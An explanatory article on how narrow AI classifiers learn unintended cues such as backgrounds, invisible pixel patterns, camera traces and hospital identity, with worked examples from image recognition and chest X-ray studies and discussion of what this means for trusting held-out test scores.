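# How unexpected behaviour in specialised AI systems comes to light, and how far such systems can be trusted

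## What specialised AI systems learn and how they are tested

A specialised, or narrow, AI system is a computer program that learns from examples to do one kind of task, such as reading chest X-rays, playing Go, driving a car, or identifying the species in photographs from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild). These systems are especially common in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had passed 1,300 by December 2025, with 1,039 of them for radiology, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

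Specialised AI systems sometimes reach the right answers by means that nobody intended, and their developers may find this out only when an answer is wrong. This can happen because an algorithm finds the rules these systems follow. A programmer who writes payroll software specifies what should happen for each input. Nobody can do that for "find the pneumonia in this image", so developers supply examples labelled with the right answers and run an algorithm that searches for a rule to reproduce them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK nuclear regulator, treats the training data as the system's real specification. It adds that engineers who could state the correct output for every input probably wouldn't need AI for the job.

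The word "parameter" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means one of the learned numbers inside a model, of which a neural network often has millions. In ordinary speech it can also mean a property of the situation that affects the result, such as the shape of an animal or the grass behind it. A clearer word for the second sense is "cue", meaning any property of the input on which a model's output depends, whether or not a person would use or notice it. As the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes, a network's internal parameters do not correspond directly to features of the thing it models, so no single number in an animal classifier stands for "has a hump". Explaining surprising behaviour is mostly a matter of identifying cues, and a person could print out every learned number and still not know which cues matter.

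### The training rule

Suppose developers have $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ (say, a photograph) and a correct answer $y_i$, called the label. A model $f$ turns inputs into outputs. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how far an output is from the label. Training then picks, from some large family $F$ of possible models, the one with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

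This is empirical risk minimisation, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes as the standard training procedure. A neural network is trained in small steps. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, works out which way to change each internal number to lower the loss, changes them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Systems that learn by trial and error, as many game-playing programs do, maximise a reward instead of matching labels, but the reward, like the loss, depends on results.

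The formula has no term for how $f$ gets from $x$ to $y$. Developers usually know what they want the function to do but have only a loose idea of how it should do it, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) centres its account on this gap. If one model identifies cows by their bodies and another by the pasture, and both have the same average loss, the training rule does not favour either.

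### Held-out tests and distribution shift

A model can score perfectly on its training data by memorising it, so developers use a held-out test, which measures the model's average error on examples kept out of training. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions that together make the test score a reliable estimate of the error to expect on new cases. The test examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the measured error approaches the true error as the test set grows. With 1,000 test images and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true figure.

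That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only new cases from the same distribution as the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets of images were produced. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that reusing test data also undermines the statistical guarantee. But if researchers had caused the drop by tuning their models to the old test set over the years, the gap would be expected to grow with newer models, and it shrank.

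A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. It can be much more obvious than the ImageNet shift. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on camera-trap photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on photographs taken at those locations on other days, and on photographs from nine new locations in the same region with the same kinds of animals. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate at the new locations was still more than double, so scenery probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

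### What "probabilistic" means

People often call these systems probabilistic, a word that describes their training better than their output. Training fits a model to frequencies. For example, if 95 of every 100 training images with grass show a cow, and grass is the only cue available, the usual loss functions are lowest when the model gives such images a "cow" score of about 0.95. The model then gives new images scores of this kind, and a threshold, rather than a random draw, turns each score into a decision.

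Once training stops and a model's internal numbers are fixed, the same image will usually get the same score every time. Exceptions include systems whose designers deliberately add random sampling and systems that keep learning during use. Adelard thinks engineers could rarely demonstrate that systems of the second kind are safe. A surprising output from an ordinary fixed model isn't necessarily random. A radiologist who runs a misread X-ray through the system again will most likely get the same misreading. Stadelmann argues in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that models of this kind can match people on average and still make errors that look nonsensical to a person, because the errors follow from the fitted frequencies rather than from anything like human reasoning.

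When a model outputs a score, its accuracy depends on where someone sets the threshold, so medical researchers often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In the cancer-risk models of *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

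The AUC measures only ranking. If a programmer halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk would see 20% on the screen. Calibration, the agreement between scores and actual frequencies, is a separate property. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many patients or too few.

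### Shortcuts and intended solutions

A model can pass a sound held-out test and then fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to tell them apart by location rather than shape.

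They describe the possible rules as sets nested inside one another. The outermost set holds every rule, including useless ones such as "say star whenever there is a white pixel". Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, some of which merely memorise it. Inside those are the rules that also pass the held-out test. The innermost set is the intended solution, which keeps working when the data changes in ways the designers would regard as irrelevant. Shortcuts pass the held-out test and fall outside that last set. For stars and moons, at least three rules pass: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As long as all the test images resemble the training images, nobody can tell from the score which rule the network follows. (Underspecification is the general name for this freedom among equally good scorers.)

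A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails in conditions where the system is meant to work. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the system's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and a network that relied on the grass would suit somebody who wanted a habitat detector.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates shortcuts that come from correlations in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of who took them. Chest X-rays can similarly carry traces of the hospital that made them. A larger and more careful sample should remove the correlation between waterbirds and the signature, but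 it won't do much about the correlation between waterbirds and water.

### A worked example: cows and camels

In the standard example, Beery and colleagues showed that a commercial image-tagging service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this into a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which most photographs of cows have green pasture behind them and most photographs of camels have desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying the background.

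Some invented numbers show how strong the pull is. Say cows and camels are equally common. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of images. The animal's shape is readable, and points to the right answer, in 90%. Given the animal, the two cues are independent. Then 1,000 photographs divide up like this:

| Cues that match the animal | Photographs | Going by background | Going by shape |
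|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 855 | right | right |
| Background only | 95 | right | wrong |
| Shape only | 45 | wrong | right |
| Neither | 5 | wrong | wrong |

A model that can use both cues should add their log odds, because the cues are independent pieces of evidence. The background gives odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the shape gives odds of 9 to 1. Their log odds are ln 19, about 2.9, and ln 9, about 2.2. When the cues agree, the model can follow either. When a cow-shaped animal stands on sand, the background outweighs the shape by about 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% chance of a camel. This matches the table, where the background is right in 95 of the 140 photographs in which the cues conflict.

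The best possible rule therefore follows the background whenever the background and shape conflict, and shape affects only how confident the rule is. This rule scores 95% on the held-out test, compared with 90% for a rule that uses shape alone, so a developer who picks the higher score will choose the system that classifies by background.

In a place where each animal is as likely to stand on grass as on sand, the accuracy of the best rule from training falls to 50%, while shape alone still scores 90%. In general, that rule's accuracy equals the share of images in which the background matches, so it beats shape only while that share stays above 90%. The AUC falls less, from about 0.99 to 0.70, because shape still affects the scores slightly.

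Following the background is correct given the data, so the training algorithm is not flawed. Real networks can do worse. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used artificial data in which they could separately set how reliable a cue was and how easy it was to extract. When the core cue was right 90% of the time and a rival cue was less reliable but much easier to extract, nonlinear networks could come to depend mainly on the rival, and deeper networks did so more. An image classifier likewise favoured the colour of a large object over that of a smaller, more informative one. Backgrounds tend to be large, so a network might well rely on the grass even if shape were the better cue.

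Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of the problem with real images of handwritten digits. They gave each digit a label that matched its shape 75% of the time, and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy under those conditions. When colour matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell to 17.1%, far below guessing. A network that saw the same digits in grey scored about 73% in both settings. Colour matched the label at different rates in the two training sets, which was a sign that it was unreliable, but the usual practice of pooling and shuffling data before splitting it hides that difference.

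Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) reports that 95% of the birds of each type in the training images have the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network fitted every training image, including those with mismatched backgrounds, and averaged 97.3% accuracy on the held-out test, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer still found a gap with standard training in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), with 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst combination. When they removed the mismatched birds from the training data, those figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%.

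Average accuracy doesn't show which inputs a system gets wrong, and this matters a great deal to people who rely on it. In the cow example, the shape rule is wrong one time in ten, whether the animal is in a pasture or on a beach. People can plan around a known rate, perhaps by having someone check the cases that matter most. The background rule is wrong only one time in twenty on the held-out test, but it gets every animal standing on the wrong ground wrong, and those are its only errors. Developers who knew this could use the system only in pastures, but those who knew only that it was 95% accurate would have no reason to worry about a beach. Adelard describes engineers as mostly lacking this kind of knowledge. The failures of a fixed model are systematic in principle, but nobody can say in advance which inputs will cause them, so in practice engineers treat them as random. The resulting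 error rate holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same as in the test.

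## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

The grass behind a cow is visible, so a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on it can test this by pasting the cow onto sand. Other cues are harder to catch because people can't see or interpret them. Researchers found such cues through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) describes a famous case in which changes too small for a person to notice led a classifier to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. At first, most researchers attributed such errors to overfitting, meaning that the network had fitted random quirks of its training images.

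### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different idea, which is that the alterations work because they change cues that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

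$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from some permitted set:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness, so it does not penalise a network for using such features.

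The experiment went as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a cut-down version of ImageNet.
2. Take each training image, say of a dog, pick a new class, say "cat", and alter the pixels very slightly until the classifier's output is "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Change the image's label to "cat".
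4. Train a new classifier on the altered and relabelled images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their proper labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the alterations had only exploited meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new classifier would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (cut-down version) |
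|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, proper labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the bottom row, every dog was relabelled "cat", and every other class was likewise given one fixed new label, so the visible content predicted the training label perfectly. A network that relied on visible content would have called real dogs cats and got almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have picked up the invisible patterns even though an obvious cue was available. In the middle row, a little of the accuracy could have come from visible features that leaked through the relabelling, but in the bottom row any such leak would have lowered the score.

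Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that resisted attacks well, so at least some of the vulnerability comes from the data. This would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features.

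The result has held up fairly well. Several groups examined it in the online journal Distill, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) thank them in *Discussion and Author Responses* for replicating and extending it. But it doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one model's particular weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from classifiers trained on labels should count as useful features.

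The experiment is also limited because its test photographs came from the same collections as its training photographs. It shows that the invisible patterns predict "cat" within CIFAR-10, but the patterns might come from cats themselves or from the way people collected the pictures.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that they do no better than chance when they try. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Their three main collections held about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients. The AUC for Asian, Black and White patients was between 0.97 and 0.99 on held-out X-rays, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when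 the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

The researchers then tried to find the cue. They checked whether obvious differences between patients could predict race without the image, and whether the networks still worked on images with parts removed or damaged.

| Information available | AUC for race |
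|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |
| Disease labels only | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |
| X-rays with no disease finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | about 0.95 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the regions that mattered most to the network covered | 0.67 or more |

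None of this identified the cue the networks were using. In most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole, and they did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. They also did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. However, performance fell sharply in one experiment, to 0.75, after training on data in which diseases were equally common across groups. Differences in disease may therefore matter more than the disease labels alone suggest.

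Later work has partly explained how classifiers identify race from medical images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in the number of pixels of each shade of grey rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that those counts alone were enough to identify race, and that Lotter separately found a large contribution from technical settings such as the direction of the X-ray view. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, likewise attributes most of the predictive power to non-biological confounders, meaning circumstances that happen to differ between the groups. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced the signal mainly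 to fat under the skin and image artefacts, and less to the heart itself. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found weaker predictions that transferred poorly between institutions. Many small differences seem to add up, some in patients' bodies and some in how staff take the pictures. But Gichoya and colleagues got good results within a single hospital and with a single type of equipment, so differences in equipment and location can't fully explain the predictions.

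A network that can learn to predict race won't necessarily use race when it is trained to detect pneumonia. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the Gichoya study, reports AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90 for predicting race using a model trained to recognise the same patient in different X-rays. When Sutariya and Petersen froze a model trained to diagnose disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race, the AUC was much lower, at 0.64 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.62 on X-rays from another. They also cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which diagnostic models held about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training had added little. However, a 2024 study described by Everyday AI found that the models most accurate at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups.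 This correlation across models is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't establish that a diagnosis depended on race.

Attempts to reduce how well models detect race from X-rays have had modest results. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs, the AUC for race on the outside collection fell from 0.62 to 0.59, with little loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70. On X-rays from the original collection, neither method changed the AUC for race much.

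### Confidence in meaningless fragments

Classifiers also use cues invisible to people in images that nobody has tampered with. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels in CIFAR-10 images that still gave 99% confidence. They removed pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least. The remaining set averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

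The researchers then cut every test image down to its top 5% of pixels. A network that scored 95.2% on whole images scored 94.8% on these fragments. Four human volunteers scored 19.2% on the fragments, though they would be expected to score about 94% on whole images. The network did no better than guessing when it was given a random 5% of pixels.

To test whether the fragments carry information about the class or networks are just overconfident, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone. These networks scored 95.0% on fragments of test images, so the fragments do carry information about the class. Some of it may come from the selection itself, because a trained network determined which pixels stayed, and their positions could reveal that network's answer.

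Researchers call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, about 9% of an image's pixels were enough on average for 90% confidence, and those pixels tended to lie near the borders. For a pizza, they mostly showed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they showed sky. Different networks also relied on different fragments. One network classified the fragments it relied on with 94.8% accuracy, but the accuracy of a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, was only 25.8% on those fragments.

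Overinterpretation also had practical drawbacks. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, so the errors tended to rest on less evidence. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing raised one network's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. The researchers think better training data matters more than changes to the method. In the World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense*, Carter says that the problem lies in the datasets, and that accuracy tests can't reveal it because the signals are valid within those datasets.

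### Why training favours some cues

When a dataset offers several cues that all work, a network can rely on an easy cue rather than a more reliable one, as Hermann and colleagues showed. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined which cues networks use when every cue is perfectly reliable.

One experiment used simple drawings with three classes. In training, every image in one class might be a red square, in another a green ellipse and in the last a blue triangle, so either colour or shape is enough to identify the class. The test images combine these colours and shapes differently. A network that puts a blue square in the same class as the blue triangles is using colour, while one that puts it with the red squares is using shape. The full experiment also included size and orientation.

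The networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two of the three kinds followed it almost perfectly, so their scores for the other cues were 33.3%, the level of chance. The third kind also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. With photographs of faces, all three kinds relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The rankings changed little over ten runs from different random starting points.

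The proposed explanation is simplicity. Scimeca and colleagues measured how small a network could be and still memorise the labels for a single cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weren't enough. They connect this to an earlier theoretical result about the probability that a network with random parameters computes a given function $f$:

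$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants. The bound shrinks exponentially as the description gets longer, so simple functions can take up far more of the space that training searches. Consistent with this, the researchers shifted the parameters of networks that classified images by shape, size or orientation, then retrained them on the ambiguous images. After large enough shifts, the retrained networks classified by colour.

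The theory is less precise than the experiment. Nobody can compute $K(f)$, so the parameter counts are a stand-in, and the formula gives only an upper limit. Networks that relied on shape also withstood larger shifts than those that relied on size, even though size is the simpler cue. Still, the ranking of cues is clear, and it helps explain why networks use patterns that people miss. Networks favour cues they can compute easily, regardless of whether people can see them.

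### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image software leave marks in photographs that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to build on. Earlier work had shown that these numbers retain traces of the camera model and of JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photo files. Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders keep these traces because the traces help predict what is in the picture. In a large set of captioned web images, for example, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

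In one experiment, researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's images with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings. As that share rose, the JPEG setting became easier to recover from the network's output. So did resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers hadn't linked to the classes. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same artificial link. A developer who tested the network only on images with that link would have concluded that it was improving.

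Natural links between JPEG settings and image classes are much weaker. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), they measured 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Weak artificial links did not noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy, so the everyday effect is probably small. It does seem to exist, since networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

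Repairs worked better here than they did for race. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning them grey during training made a network much less sensitive to the traces, and raised its accuracy on sketches of objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. An extra layer, added after training to suppress JPEG traces, also suppressed other traces, although it sometimes made encoders perform worse if they weren't very sensitive already. The more sensitive networks were better at detecting AI-generated pictures, so someone who wants to do that might prefer not to suppress the traces.

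### Are such cues faults?

Carter and colleagues treat meaningless cues as a pathology, since a model that depends on them may fail on images from another source. If they are right, a high score that depends on such cues is a poor reason to trust a model, and developers should remove the cues or train networks not to use them. But Buckner notes that when Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features, accuracy on natural images fell.

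Others think these patterns are real regularities that people miss. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other feature that predicts equally well. In medicine, Glocker and colleagues, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, mention networks that predict smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and others that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays. A rule against using anything a doctor can't see would have excluded these findings. But anyone who accepts this view has to trust a system on its results, because they can't check its reasons by eye. Ilyas and colleagues say that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that looks sensible to a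 doctor may therefore leave out features the model used.

Buckner argues that both sides overlook artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the data and the way a system processes it. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It helps work out where the sun was, but it can be mistaken for an object in the scene. People also shouldn't dismiss every cue they can't perceive, since some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real patterns in plumage that looks plain to us. Whether to rely on a cue therefore depends on where it comes from and what the system is for.

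Buckner suggests working out which design choices produce which artefacts, and checking whether the same feature appears when applying quite different methods to the same data. Another test is to change the feature and see whether the thing it predicts also changes. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest used to give Buckner a visual migraine, so the migraine predicted the forest very well, but treating it with a pill would not have changed the trees.

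I'd put it more strongly than "it depends" for some of these cases.

No single verdict would be right for all the cues that people can't see. JPEG traces are clearly artefacts, because re-saving a photograph changes them without changing the cat in it. The race cue persists across different networks and hospitals, which is evidence of a real regularity, but part of it depends on the direction of the X-ray view, which staff could change without changing anything about the patient. The retinal findings seem more like the birds' plumage.

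A user who doesn't know where a cue comes from can't tell when a new scanner or software update will stop the cue from predicting the right answer. Checking case by case also requires someone to suspect a cue first. Even Gichoya and colleagues, who knew which ability they were investigating, couldn't isolate the features behind it.

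## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Some cues in a medical image depend on where it was taken and give a doctor no information about the patient's illness. Testing a classifier on held-out images from the same places as its training set can't reveal whether it relies on such cues. External validation, which means testing on data from a place or population that supplied no training data, is more likely to. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used external validation on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and knew of no earlier study that had done so for neural networks in radiology.

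Researchers gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

| Training X-rays | AUC on held-out test | AUC at other hospitals |
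|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network trained on both hospitals was hardly better at finding pneumonia within either hospital than a network trained there alone. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of its held-out test and 0.733 on the NIH part. The held-out test as a whole greatly exaggerated the benefit of pooling the data, making the network look far better than the other two. Pooling may have helped a little, since this network got the highest score of the three in Indiana, though only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, as might suit a screening programme, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the held-out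 test and 77% of those in Indiana.

### Why the hospital alone ranks patients well

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of pneumonia-free X-rays that do. When the rule compares a random case with a random non-case, it gets the pair right if the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from NIH, and it ties if both are from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives

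$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

Of the 15,868 positive X-rays, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so $a$ is 0.915. Of the 138,648 negative X-rays, 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, so $b$ is 0.201. The AUC is therefore about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on the test images. They added this comparison only after outside review.

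The same arithmetic explains the pooled network's 0.931. In about 25% of all pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and on those the network's AUC was 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital. For the total to reach 0.931, it must have ranked about 98% of the remaining pairs correctly. The hospital-only rule, which uses no information from the lungs, also ranks about 98% of those correctly. So nearly all of the network's advantage over that rule came on pairs from the same hospital.

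### Changing only the prevalence

This arithmetic doesn't prove that the network used the hospital as a cue, because Mount Sinai's patients might have had such obvious pneumonia that a network using only signs of disease in their lungs would have ranked them just as well. To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The hospital-only column below applies the formula above to these proportions.

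| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, held-out test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did equally well on both tests when the hospital carried no information, but when it did, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The five networks ranked in exactly the opposite order on the two tests, so a developer who picked the one with the highest held-out score would have picked the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest), so their fall is less certain than the rise in the held-out scores. But the gap between the two tests was statistically significant for all four lopsided sets and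 absent for the balanced one.

### Details that people noticed afterwards

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were individually enough for 95% confidence that the picture came from NIH. This suggests a clue spread across the whole image, such as processing or file compression.

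Building a system for one hospital wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could also use the department as a cue for the disease. The researchers later looked through the images and worked out how the network could tell the departments apart. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and they carried distinctive text.

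Even the difference in prevalence was partly an artefact. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A network that learned to associate Mount Sinai with pneumonia had therefore learned something about how radiologists there write reports. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were also bedside scans of patients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

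### COVID-19 detectors

In the pneumonia study, the hospital was a strong but imperfect cue. In 2020, several groups published COVID-19 detectors trained on data in which the source of an X-ray always matched its label. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available, so these groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset, taking the positives from a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used.

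Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). In the formula above, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so a rule that recognises the source has a perfect AUC without detecting any disease. Methods that train a network to ignore the source can't help, because a network that ignored the source completely would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

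The researchers also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with positives and negatives both from the Valencia region of Spain. But the negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several and from a later period. DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the first. When tested on the other dataset, the first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%.

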